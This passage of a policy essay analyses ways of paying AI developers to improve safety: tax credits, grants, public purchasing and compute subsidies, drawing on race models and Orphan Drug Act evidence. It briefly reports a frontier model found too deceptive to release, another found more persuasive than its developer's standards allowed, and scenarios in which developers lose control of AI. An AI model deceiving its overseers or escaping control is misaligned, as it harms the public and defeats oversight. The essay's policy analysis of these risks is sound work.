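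Their other paper from 2000, *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, tested rewards. In one experiment, students answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. Those paid nothing per correct answer got about 28 right on average, while those paid a tenth of a shekel, worth about three US cents, got 23. Students paid one shekel or three got about 34. In another experiment, pairs of teenagers went from door to door collecting for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average. Pairs promised 1% of what they raised, paid from separate funds, collected 154, and those promised 10% collected 219.

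A tiny payment made results worse in both cases. A larger one improved the test scores but did not fully make up for the motivation it displaced among the charity collectors, who were working for a good cause. Safety research is more like collecting for charity, because many people choose it out of concern about AI. However, the payments to forest owners in Uganda caused no measurable crowding out, perhaps because they were large enough to cover the lost timber income.

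None of these studies involved a large company. A board deciding whether to spend $40 million on security will compare costs and benefits, and it is unlikely to refuse a grant because being paid makes doing good less satisfying. But a company's decisions also depend on its staff, and the threat of resignations can lower c, the developer's net cost in the compliance condition. Suppose engineers insist on a test that no law requires, and keeping them is worth $5 million to the developer. If a $2 million grant made them see the test as something the company does for money, and they stopped insisting on it, c would rise by $5 million while the payment offset only $2 million, so the developer would be less likely to run the test than before.

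Payment could also increase care. A safety team that brings in public money might have more influence with the finance department, and engineers might take a grant as a sign that the government values their work. Without a study of companies, we can't tell which effect is stronger. Crowding out seems the least serious of the three problems for expensive measures such as security upgrades and delays, where the payment would be large and companies would bear little of the cost out of goodwill. It deserves more attention for cheap measures that depend on individual employees, such as raising a concern about a test result. A small bonus for each report could easily discourage people who would have spoken up without pay, so a government that wants more reports should leave them unpaid and spend the money on protecting the people who make them.

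## Tax credits, grants and public purchasing

In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) asked Congress to give AI developers a tax credit worth a quarter of their spending on safety research. It wanted Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). ARI's proposal and a longer plan from two law professors are among the most specific American proposals for paying developers to make AI safer.

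### The two plans

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25% tax credit for investments in eight fields of research, including defences against hackers, data privacy and alignment (making AI systems act in line with human values). To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on this research than it did the year before, publish the findings and keep a public policy on how it manages risk. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

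California has since required large developers to publish safety frameworks, so the policy condition now adds little. The publication condition adds more, because other developers could use the findings. But it makes the research less valuable to the company that pays for it, so part of the credit only offsets that loss. A developer could withhold sensitive details for security reasons, and it would have a commercial motive to interpret that exception broadly.

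In *Racing to Safety* (2026), Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate that AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe. They propose a tax credit for safety research, tax incentives for customers who buy secure AI products, and a rule that takes tax benefits back from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. They argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable "without making capability research unprofitable", which matters to politicians who fear losing ground to China.

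The tax scholar Doron Narotzki reviewed a 2025 draft of the plan. According to Narotzki, the draft's research credit would cover spending that officials could verify, such as tests of how a model withstands attack, and buyers would get a credit for products that met standards from bodies such as NIST, the federal standards agency. Developers that caused foreseeable harm would pay a tax surcharge. The draft acknowledged that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI and that companies could move abroad to avoid the penalties.

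Taking credits back after a safety failure would reduce moral hazard, because a careless developer could lose the money. But the developer could lose only what it had received, and the threat of repaying $15 million would do little to stop a release worth $200 million. The threat would also give the developer another reason to hide a failure.

### A quarter of what?

If a developer raises its spending on safety research from $200 million to $260 million, the cost of ARI's 25% credit depends on whether it applies to the full $260 million or only to the $60 million increase.

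| | Credit on all spending | Credit on the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Credit paid | $65m | $15m |
| Public cost per extra $1 of research, if the credit caused the whole $60m increase | $1.08 | $0.25 |
| The same, if the developer would have spent $240m anyway | $3.25 | $0.75 |

With a credit on all spending, the government would pay $65 million for at most $60 million of extra work, so it would do better to buy the research directly. The developer would also profit from the increase.

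ARI's memo seems to mean a credit on all qualifying spending. It applies the 25% to "qualifying investments" and lists the rise over the previous year as a separate test that a developer has to pass. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, ARI's explanation of the plan, Haykel gives the example of a developer with $40 million of qualifying investments and takes 25% of the full amount, without considering the previous year's spending. Yet Haykel also writes that the test ensures the credit rewards new investment and doesn't subsidise existing work, which only a credit on the increase would do.

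A credit on all spending also creates a large jump at the threshold. A developer that spent $200 million last year would get nothing for spending $200 million again, but about $50 million for spending one dollar more. Almost any growing developer would cross the threshold without changing its plans.

Haykel's example also mistakenly treats a $10 million tax credit as $10 million of tax-exempt income. A credit reduces the tax a company owes, while a deduction or exemption reduces the income on which it pays tax. At the federal corporate rate of 21%, exempting $10 million would save the developer only $2.1 million, about 5% of its spending on safety research. An online sketch, *Tax incentives for AI safety*, considered letting companies deduct an extra 50% of their safety costs, which would save them 10.5 cents per dollar spent at the same rate. Its author saw more problems than benefits and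 didn't think the idea was promising.

### Why last year's spending is a poor baseline

A credit on the increase looks like much better value, but comparing each year with the one before weakens it. An extra dollar of research this year earns 25 cents. It also raises next year's baseline by a dollar, so the developer loses 25 cents of credit next year, provided that it is still increasing its spending. If t is the credit rate and r is the return the developer could earn on its money elsewhere, the net subsidy is:

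t − t/(1 + r)

With a 25% credit and a 10% return, the developer gains 2.3 cents per dollar spent, and only because it gets the money a year early.

The rule also rewards uneven spending. A developer that spends $260 million every year gets no credit after the first increase. If it alternates between $200 million and $320 million, its average spending is the same, but it collects a $30 million credit every second year. The developer would find it hard to hire and dismiss researchers on that schedule, but it could fairly easily bunch large computing jobs into alternate years.

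A credit on all spending can also make one-off projects more expensive. Suppose the developer plans to spend $260 million this year and $261 million next year, and is considering adding a $40 million study this year. The study would earn another $10 million in credit now, but it would raise next year's threshold to $300 million. The developer would miss that threshold and lose a credit of about $65 million, so the study would cost it about $95 million overall, more than twice what it would cost without the credit.

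A fixed baseline from before the proposal would preserve the full 25 cents, but only until it went out of date. Another option is to pay only for safety spending above a set share of a developer's total research budget. That baseline would rise as the developer grew, and one extra safety project would hardly affect it.

### What research credits have achieved

Many countries already give tax relief for research and development (R&D) of any kind. Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues studied 19 countries from 2000 to 2021 in *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (2025). They grouped firms by country, industry and size, and compared how R&D spending changed when governments made tax relief more or less generous. On average, a dollar of relief led to about 60 cents of extra R&D spending.

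This average hides a big difference between small and large firms. Appelt and colleagues measured each group's elasticity, the percentage by which research rises when its after-tax price falls by 1%. If e is the elasticity and s is the share of the cost that the government covers, each dollar of relief produces this much extra research:

e / (1 − s(1 − e))

The table applies their formula to a 25% credit on all research spending.

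| Firm size | Elasticity | Extra research per $1 of relief |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.3 | $1.21 |
| Medium | 1.0 | $1.00 |
| Large | 0.3 | $0.36 |

An article on VoxEU reports similar results, with each euro of tax relief producing 1.4 euros of research at small firms, 1 euro at medium-sized firms and 0.4 euros at firms with at least 250 employees. Appelt and colleagues found an elasticity of essentially zero for firms that are both large and research-intensive, as frontier developers are.

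A shortage of credit seems to explain part of the difference. Banks are reluctant to lend against scientists' salaries, so a small firm may have good projects that it can't afford. Appelt and colleagues found that tax relief had especially strong effects on young firms. Small firms also responded more than large ones in their spending on researchers and materials, but not on machinery and buildings, which can serve as security for a loan. A frontier developer that can raise billions of dollars from investors has probably already funded the projects it thinks worthwhile.

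Tax credits for increases in R&D spending tend to produce more research per dollar of public money than credits for all R&D spending, according to *Impacts of R&D Tax Incentives*, a set of OECD slides. But Appelt and colleagues found that take-up was about 9 percentage points lower for credits for increases, although other differences between countries may explain some of the gap.

### The Orphan Drug Act

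These studies measure a firm's total research, but a safety credit could succeed by moving money from other projects without raising the total. Arbel therefore prefers to compare a safety credit with the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American drug companies a credit for half the cost of clinical trials for rare diseases. In Arbel's view, the companies had plenty of money and the credit changed "where the next marginal dollar went".

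The act changed what companies worked on. Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, compared rare diseases with other uncommon diseases that didn't qualify, and estimated that the act raised the number of new trials for long-recognised rare diseases by 68%. By that estimate, companies ran 168 trials for every 100 that would have happened anyway. If all the trials cost the same and every company claimed the credit, the government paid for the equivalent of 84 trials to get 68 extra ones, or about $1.24 for each extra dollar of research. That is expensive, but less than half the $2.75 implied by the formula above for large firms.

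The credit may not explain all of the increase in trials, because the act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales and help from the Food and Drug Administration, as *Pharmaceutical policy and innovation for rare diseases* explains. Yin thought the exclusive sales mattered little because most of these drugs could be patented anyway. Matheny (2013), in *The Economics of Pharmaceutical Development*, found no significant jump in prescriptions at the limit of 200,000 American patients, below which a disease counts as rare. This doesn't contradict the increase in trials, since more trials need not lead to more prescriptions. Matheny suggested that the act's incentives raised prices and so made the drugs less available.

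Some companies gamed the limit by dividing a common disease into narrow subtypes, each rare enough to qualify. Yin found that they did this most for diseases not far above the limit. Companies couldn't market a drug for uses outside the approved subtype, so they had more sales to lose when the disease was more common. Doctors prescribed the resulting drugs about four times as often as other rare-disease drugs approved for similar numbers of patients, which suggests that their real market was much larger than the official one. At least a quarter of the trials that the act produced were for artificially divided diseases. At least a tenth were trials that companies would have run anyway and had relabelled.

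Congress originally tried to avoid subsidizing drugs that companies would have developed anyway. The first version of the Orphan Drug Act required a company to show that its drug would be unprofitable. This was difficult and expensive to prove, and few companies responded, so in 1984 Congress based eligibility on the number of patients instead. An AI safety credit would involve the same choice. Developers could rarely prove that they wouldn't have done the research without the credit, but a simple list of eligible subjects would encourage them to relabel other work as safety research.

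Bagley, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *The Orphan Drug Act at 35*, doubted that the act still brought many extra drugs to market. By then, companies could charge much more for treating rare diseases, and genetic markers had made it easier to define small groups of patients. Orphan drugs' share of spending on brand-name drugs had grown from 7.3% in 1995–2005 to 20.6% in 2006–2016. As a market changes, a subsidy that once changed companies' decisions can end up paying them for what they would do anyway. This could happen quickly in AI if customers start to demand the safety work that the government is paying for.

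The cost of a tax credit also grows without any new decision by Congress. The Treasury expected the orphan drug credit to cost $15.3 billion in 2027, up from $2.3 billion in 2017, according to BioCentury's *Tax reform bill cuts Orphan tax credit* (2017). Congress halved the rate to 25% later in 2017. *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction* (Yang, 2022) linked the cut to a fall in the number of drugs in development, which suggests the credit was still having some effect.

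### Can a credit redirect the next dollar?

The drug evidence partly supports Arbel, because rich companies did shift research towards the subsidised diseases, but they could sell any drug that worked. *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008), a later version of the study, found a more limited effect on rarer diseases. Yin explained that a tax credit lowers the cost of research but doesn't increase the revenue from it. For the rarest diseases, the act mostly produced a one-off increase in treatments, probably from drugs that companies had already discovered and shelved. Much AI safety research resembles work on these diseases because it produces nothing to sell, though some of it makes products more reliable.

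A research credit can shift a developer's spending toward safety when the choice between projects is already close. The credit covers part of a project's cost, but the developer also considers the value of the project it gives up. Suppose a month on a cluster of chips costs $10 million, whichever team uses it, and the developer expects $30 million of value from the capabilities team and $28 million from the safety team. A 25% credit adds $2.5 million to the value of the safety project, which is enough to change the decision. If the safety project were worth only $20 million, the credit would make no difference.

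OpenAI's record suggests that many decisions about safety spending aren't close enough for a modest subsidy to change them. The company promised a fifth of its computing power to a safety team in 2023, but by Arbel's account the team got 1% to 2%. OpenAI disbanded it within a year. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". The company had chips but preferred to use them for something else. Arbel sees the low starting point as an opportunity, since even modest subsidies could help safety teams argue for more. That may be true of small projects, but a 25% credit would hardly have persuaded OpenAI to increase the team's share tenfold.

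Competition can also make the cost of research almost irrelevant. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites reports that in 2024 OpenAI rushed its safety tests of GPT-4o to stay ahead of rivals, and that an internal analysis after the launch found the model more persuasive than the company's own standards allowed. More thorough testing would have taken more time, and a tax credit on the testers' wages wouldn't have compensated OpenAI for that. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn's economic model of this kind of race. If rivals set the pace, a credit is unlikely to compensate a developer for delay, though it may still pay for research that runs alongside development.

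### Developers that make no profit

A company that owes no tax can't use an ordinary credit. Google can use one to reduce the tax on its advertising profits, but a company that only develops AI may spend more than it earns for years. The orphan drug credit lets companies carry unused amounts forward, but those amounts lose value over time. At a 10% annual return, a $15 million credit that a developer can't use for five years is worth $9.3 million today.

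Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, so that the government pays developers in cash for any part of the credit that exceeds their tax bill, or letting developers sell it to companies that do owe tax. If buyers paid 90 cents on the dollar for a $15 million credit, the developer would get $13.5 million immediately and the buyers would keep $1.5 million of public money, a loss that a refund avoids. Appelt and colleagues found that take-up was about 8 percentage points higher when credits were refundable. If the credit could be neither refunded nor sold, it would favour technology conglomerates over specialist developers, whatever their safety record.

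### Rewards through customers

Arbel also wants to reward developers through their customers, with a tax credit of perhaps 10% for people and businesses that use certified AI services. A developer with $10 billion of eligible sales could gain up to $1 billion a year from certification, depending on how much of the credit it captured through higher prices or extra sales. A reward of that size could even affect the timing of a release, and foreign developers would want it too. Arbel compares the credit with American tax breaks for energy-efficient appliances, which led manufacturers abroad to redesign their products.

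But if five such developers qualified, the credit would cost the government $5 billion a year, even if all five had met the standard before it was introduced. Like the subsidies that Fullerton and Mohr examined, the credit could also raise total risk by making AI cheaper to use.

Governments can also make safety measures a condition of their own purchases, which costs them less than grants or tax credits. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At a hypothetical 20% profit margin, a developer would earn at most $40 million from such a contract. If it had to spend $30 million on safety measures before bidding, that would be worthwhile if it was sure to win, but not if it had only an even chance, because its expected profit before that spending would be at most $20 million. The government was going to buy AI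 services anyway, so the main drawbacks for it would be higher bids and a smaller choice of models.

The condition should apply to the whole company. If it covered only the product the government buys, a developer could protect a special government version and leave its other models unchanged.

The government has limited bargaining power when only a few companies make the best models, because refusing to buy from one of them may mean using a worse product. It can also use that power to weaken safeguards. Arbel cites the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, as evidence that federal purchasing matters even to leading developers. But in that dispute, the department wanted Anthropic to place fewer limits on military use of its models.

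### Grants, prizes and security help

A grant pays for research in advance, so it is most useful to people who have ideas but no money. Appelt and colleagues found that an extra dollar of direct support, such as a grant, was associated with about $1.80 of extra research spending. They warned that firms planning more research are also more likely to apply, so the true effect may be smaller. In July 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute and its partners launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. A fund like this has a fixed budget and can support universities and small companies, where a lack of money is more likely to prevent the work. But outside researchers can't secure a frontier developer's servers or make the developer delay a release.

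Prizes pay only for success. A developer that cared only about the average payoff would spend up to $10 million for a one-in-ten chance of winning a $100 million prize. The government doesn't have to check how much anyone spent, but it must define success in advance. Prizes therefore suit a narrow problem, such as detecting a known kind of hidden behaviour in a model, better than a general aim such as making AI trustworthy.

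A government can also promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. Arbel's example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that used federal purchasing power to speed up the development of COVID-19 vaccines. For AI, Arbel proposes a charter for developers that lead on safety, which would give them priority in federal purchasing, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data for safety research.

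Governments can also give developers help they can't buy, such as security clearances. An intelligence agency may know which foreign hackers are targeting a developer and what methods they use, but it can share classified details only with people who have clearance. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that defence and intelligence agencies help leading developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders. Unlike cash, such help can't easily be diverted to making models more capable, and developers couldn't have obtained it on their own. It could therefore have higher additionality than a tax credit, even if it costs the government much less. But withholding it from careless developers would leave their models easier to steal, so it makes more sense to offer basic warnings to every frontier developer and reserve extra help for those that meet a security standard.

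## Compute subsidies and rewards in a development race

Computing power, or compute, is easier for a developer to turn into a stronger model than a security clearance is. Developers use the same chips to serve customers, train more capable models and make those models safer. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that compute used for safety can't be used to serve customers or train the next model. Anthropic's filing to go public describes the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool", according to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026).

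Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips and uses 50 of them for safety research. The government lends it another 40 on condition that they run only safety work. The developer can comply by using the 40 new chips for safety while moving 40 of its own from safety to capability research. Safety research still has 50 chips, and the public has paid for faster development. A subsidy that produces no additional safety research wastes money if it is given as cash, but could also increase the danger if it is given as compute.

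### Cheaper chips for everyone

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled how the price of compute affects safety in a race. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. If it uses X_P for performance and X_S for safety, it produces:

P = B·X_P^β

S = A·X_S^α·P^(−θ)

P is the system's performance. S is the odds that the developer doesn't cause a disaster, so an S of 4 means odds of four to one, or an 80% chance of safety. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how strongly extra compute raises safety and performance. For example, when β is 0.5, quadrupling X_P doubles performance.

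The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of safety unless the developer also does more safety work. The exponent is low or negative in markets where only safe products perform well. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they weren't safe.

In the model, a developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of all developers' performance. The winner collects a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss. In the main version, any developer can cause a disaster, so if two developers each have an 80% chance of not causing one, the chance of avoiding disaster is 64%. In another version, only the winner can cause a disaster.

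Putting the first formula into the second gives:

S = (A/B^θ)·X_S^α·X_P^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both amounts of compute by c, its odds of safety change by a factor of c^(α − θβ). When θ is greater than α/β, the exponent is negative, so increasing both amounts by the same factor makes a disaster more likely.

Cheaper compute pushes developers towards this kind of expansion. In the model, the benefit of a 1% increase in either kind of compute depends on the risk of disaster and the state of the race, but not on the price of chips. So as long as the risk is unchanged, a developer wants to spend as much money on each kind as before. If the price falls by three-quarters, the same spending buys four times as much of both. The table shows the effect when α and β are both 0.5, so α/β is 1.

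| | Before | After, if θ = 0.5 | After, if θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in each developer's odds of safety | | × 1.41 | × 0.71 |
| Chance that one developer avoids disaster | 80% | 85% | 74% |
| Chance that two developers both avoid it | 64% | 72% | 55% |

Developers would then adjust their spending to the new level of risk. Jensen and colleagues calculated numerically where these adjustments end and found that, for identical developers, cheaper compute still lowers safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. They checked this for many combinations of values but didn't prove it.

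In practice, a government doesn't know θ. Jensen and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which language models trained to be harmless improved with size about as well as models trained to be helpful. That is mildly encouraging, but those models were far weaker than today's. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than the model before it but too deceptive to release, which suggests that safety can get harder to achieve as performance rises.

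The number of developers may also matter. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make a catastrophe less likely, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety. Above a critical number of firms, more resources make a catastrophe more likely. With that many firms, they expect AGI to do them more harm than good on average, but they keep racing because a catastrophe would hit them even if they dropped out.

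Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. That might work in the model, but a government can't easily tell whether the number of competitors is above or below the critical number. An unconditional compute subsidy is therefore a gamble with large sums under either model.

### Helping one developer

A government could instead subsidise a single developer, perhaps the one it trusts most. Jensen and colleagues found that a small subsidy of this kind can make a disaster more likely, while a very large subsidy makes one very unlikely.

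Suppose two developers both have a performance of 100, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one of them improved its performance by 10%, its chance would rise by 2.4 percentage points. Now suppose a modest subsidy raises that developer's performance to 120. Another 10% would still add about 2.4 points, so it is under almost as much pressure to race as before. Its rival is now behind and may cut back on safety to catch up. But if a huge subsidy raised the developer's performance to 10,000, another 10% would add less than a tenth of a point. The developer could then use its cheap compute for safety, and the rival would have little hope of catching up however much it cut back on safety.

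The huge subsidy works in the model because the prize is fixed, so a developer almost sure to win gains little from more performance. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result may fail if developers also want advanced AI sooner for its own sake. A real developer with no serious rivals could still earn more by selling a better model. The government would also create a monopoly and have to sell compute almost free to a company whose rivals spend billions of dollars on compute.

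With a moderate subsidy, the best choice of recipient depends on θ. In one set of examples, one developer is twice as productive as the other and the subsidy halves the price of compute. When θ is fairly high, subsidising the stronger developer is better, because a bigger lead relieves some of the pressure on it. When θ is higher still, subsidising nobody is best. When θ is low and either developer could cause a disaster, subsidising the stronger one is worse than subsidising the weaker one, because the weaker one cuts corners as it falls further behind.

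Subsidizing the more cautious developer can backfire, because a careless rival may take bigger risks to keep up. If the government subsidizes the careless developer instead, that developer may feel less pressure to take risks once it has the lead, and the careful one won't sacrifice as much safety to compete. Jensen and colleagues found that helping the careful developer was reliably better only when its rival thought safety was extremely easy and only the winner could cause a disaster. So a reputation for caution isn't enough to justify a compute grant, and the government also has to consider how the developers that didn't get one will react.

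### Discounts that depend on safety

The summary of this work for general readers, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone isn't an especially promising way to improve safety. A discount for developers that pass a safety audit is probably much better. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager then compared three policies in a follow-up, which Jensen summarises in *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*:

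- a discount on compute that developers use for safety research
- a subsidy on all of a developer's spending if an auditor certifies that its plans meet a safety threshold
- a penalty for developers that fail to meet the threshold

The certified subsidy, the penalty and the discount on safety compute generally do more for safety than compute that developers can use as they like. The certified subsidy and the penalty can be significantly more cost-effective than the discount and can produce significantly more safety. Jensen offers the full paper on request.

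Under the earlier model, a discount on safety compute might improve safety less than hoped. With α at 0.5, halving the price lets a developer double X_S for the same money, which raises its odds of safety by 41%. But a disaster is then less likely to destroy the prize, so winning is worth more and further safety work is less urgent. Each developer therefore has a reason to shift its own money towards performance, which undoes part of the gain.

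A certified subsidy limits this shift, because the developer loses the subsidy if its odds of safety fall below the threshold. Suppose θ is 1.5 and a developer that only just qualifies uses its subsidised compute to raise performance by 10%. Its odds of safety fall by about 13%. To keep both the certificate and the performance gain, it has to use a third more compute for safety than before.

If a developer spends $1 billion on compute, a 10% subsidy is worth $100 million. This is the payment s in the compliance condition, so the developer would accept up to $100 million in net safety costs to qualify, even with no penalty. At the same rate, a developer spending $10 billion would receive $1 billion. Without a cap, much of the budget would go to the companies with the most compute.

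The threshold applies to the safety a developer will achieve after receiving the subsidy. Jensen distinguishes this from picking a developer that already seems safer than its rivals, since such a developer might become less careful once it has the subsidy. Because any developer can qualify, a rival has a reason to improve its safety as well as its speed.

Penalties give a similar incentive without handing anyone more compute. Jensen suggests that developers might even welcome them, because each might prefer a race in which everyone is careful but would risk falling behind if it were careful alone. A penalty that stops rivals from skimping on safety could leave all developers better off, and they might want it to be severe.

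### Speed as a reward

In Jensen's model, developers choose how much compute to spend on safety. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) simplifies this to a choice between following safety precautions and ignoring them. Precautions require money and, more importantly, time. A developer that ignores them moves faster but may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains. The first developer to finish wins a large prize, and two that finish together share it.

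Suppose cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and carries a 60% risk of disaster. The table shows the developer's average earnings per round of development, if the prize is worth 100 a round to a careful developer that wins alone. It leaves out each round's costs and profits, which are small compared with the prize.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 50 | 0 |
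| Developer cuts corners | 60 | 30 |

Two careful developers earn 50 each, while two that cut corners earn 30 each. But a developer earns more by cutting corners whatever its rival does, and a careful developer always loses the race to one that cuts corners.

The outcome depends on the risk. If cutting corners multiplies speed by v, two careful developers do better than two reckless ones when the risk is above 1 − 1/v, which is 33% when v is 1.5. Han and colleagues also assume that developers tend to copy whichever strategy is more successful. When careful and reckless rivals are equally common, being careful pays better only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3v), or 78%. So there are three zones:

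- Below 33%, developers cut corners, and do better on average because of it.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better if everyone were careful, but cutting corners spreads anyway.
- Above 78%, the risk is high enough for developers to choose precautions without any outside incentive.

Han and colleagues then let careful developers reward careful rivals and punish reckless ones. The rewards come from rivals rather than a government, and they speed up the recipient's work. A developer might reward a careful rival by sharing knowledge or lending staff, which slows its own work. It might punish a reckless rival by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, which also slows its own work somewhat.

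Rewards work only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. Careful developers normally move at a speed of 1. Suppose two of them each give up 1.5 units of speed to make the other 3 units faster. Both then move at 2.5, compared with 1.5 for a reckless developer. The level of risk above which these careful developers tend to do better than reckless ones falls from 78% to 44%. But a careful developer that accepts help and gives none does even better, so few developers keep giving rewards, even though the rewards help careful development spread.

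In the middle zone, punishment usually reduces reckless behaviour at least as much as rewards do. It can work even when it slows the punisher as much as the rival, because a strong enough punishment stops both developers and the reckless one never finishes to claim the prize. Rewards do better only when giving them slows the giver a lot but speeds up the recipient much more.

Punishment can also do harm by deterring developers from risks worth taking, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. At a 20% risk, two reckless developers would earn 60 each, compared with 50 each if they were careful. Cheap and powerful punishments can still push them into being careful, while rewards leave them free to take the risk and earn more. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when it is clearly dangerous.

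This argument for rewards is weaker for frontier AI, because the model includes only developers' gains and losses. In the example, cutting corners earns the two developers an extra 20 between them. A 20% chance of causing more than 100 in damage to the public would outweigh that gain. If a disaster could kill many people, the zone in which regulation does more harm than good would be much smaller than the model suggests.

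These results also aren't evidence for government grants, because cash doesn't change who wins the race in this model, and a small grant would be worth little compared with the prize. Free compute is a closer match, since it could make careful developers faster. If a government raised a careful developer's speed to 1.5, that developer would no longer lose to a reckless rival, and no other developer would have to slow down to help it. But Han and colleagues assume that careful development is safe at any speed. If θ is high, as in the worrying case of Jensen's model, the extra speed would itself add to the danger.

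### Where safety compute should come from

If the government doesn't supply more chips, a developer has to take compute for safety from either its customers or its capability research. Gan compares these options in a scenario that starts when AI can automate software engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months, and the developer uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Its chance of losing control of the AI is 75%.

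These numbers come partly from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and partly from Gan's own assumptions. They aren't estimates, and Gan also tries a starting risk of 25%.

Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers every later risk. Taking compute for it from customers gives them less service but leaves capability progress on schedule. If the compute comes from capability research instead, customers keep their share but wait longer for better models, and safety researchers have more time before each new level of capability. In the main example, moving compute from capability research to safety research reduces total risk by 25% more than moving the same amount from customers.

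Halving the share of compute for capability research postpones the end of the period by only about four months, from month 18 to month 22. Gan assumes that a research programme with half the compute moves at about 70% of its former pace, and that total compute doubles every six months.

Safety compute can come from customers or from capability research, and Gan compares the two by how much risk each removes per unit of service that customers lose. The better source depends mainly on what happens to the research chips after the race. If more than 63.5% of all compute could then serve customers, they gain from an early finish, so it is better to take safety compute from customers now. If less than that could serve them, they lose little from a delay, and capability research should contribute too.

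Anthropic's accounts suggest that compute for safety should come from capability research. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so at least 73% went to research, model development, internal use and free users. In Gan's model, taking compute from capability research is always cheaper than taking it from customers once research uses more than 64% of compute. But the 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%. The answer also depends on how much customers value extra service, which nobody can measure precisely.

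In the scenario, a regulator that lets customers lose 11.5% of their service during the 18 months can raise the safety share from 5% to 14.8%, which reduces the risk from 75% to 58%. Using more of the safety compute early reduces the risk further, to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows. If the risk starts at 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

Gan doesn't consider a subsidy, but the size of one is easy to estimate. A developer with 100 units of compute would need about 11.5 more, all for safety, to raise its safety share from 5% to 14.8% without taking any from other uses. If the developer spends $10 billion a year on compute, the extra compute would cost about $1.15 billion. The subsidy would also have to grow as quickly as the developer's own compute to maintain that share. And because the developer wouldn't have to slow its capability research,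 the public wouldn't get the extra safety that a delay brings.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes paying developers to change how they use the compute they already have. If AI systems begin to automate AI research in ways that pose severe risks, the government would give companies incentives to move compute and staff from that work to safety research, or to serving customers and developing new applications. This would avoid adding chips to the race. However, the government would need to know how much risky research a company would otherwise have done, and the company would have a reason to exaggerate that amount.

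### More safety research without a speed limit

Competition reduces what extra safety compute can achieve. Gan's companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), models three competing developers, again starting from a 75% risk. Requiring every developer to spend 25% of its compute on safety would reduce the risk to 53.6%. A common limit on the share of compute used for capability research, set to suit the developers as a group, would reduce it to 4.1%.

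The difference is so large partly because Gan assumes diminishing returns to safety compute. Five times as much safety compute makes safety knowledge grow only 62% faster. The common limit stretches the dangerous period from 18 months to 69, which gives that knowledge far longer to accumulate. Half of the original rate of learning requires no safety compute, so waiting is valuable even without more safety research. If safety researchers learned little from the extra time, slowing down would help much less. The 4.1% figure also depends on the assumption that the danger ends when the period does.

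Safety subsidies may not slow a development race if they don't change what developers gain from speed. In late September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed and no penalties. Gan expects the audits to lower risk somewhat without slowing the race, because each developer still gains as much from going faster. A subsidy that paid for the same controls would also leave that incentive unchanged.

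Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). In their model, two firms can develop AI without risk of disaster as long as its capability stays below a safety threshold, which rises as safety research advances. Even if the threshold rises almost as fast as the firms can increase capability, both may race past it because each expects the other to. A government could therefore pay for very rapid progress in safety research and still not end the race.

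Paying a single developer to slow down would also achieve much less than a common rule. In Gan's model, when one developer adopts the slower pace that would suit the whole group, its rivals slow down only part of the way. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that one firm's commitment can calm the others, if it is convincing. A public contract that the developer can't easily leave might convince rivals that it will keep to the slower pace, but a secret or temporary payment wouldn't.

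### Compute schemes so far

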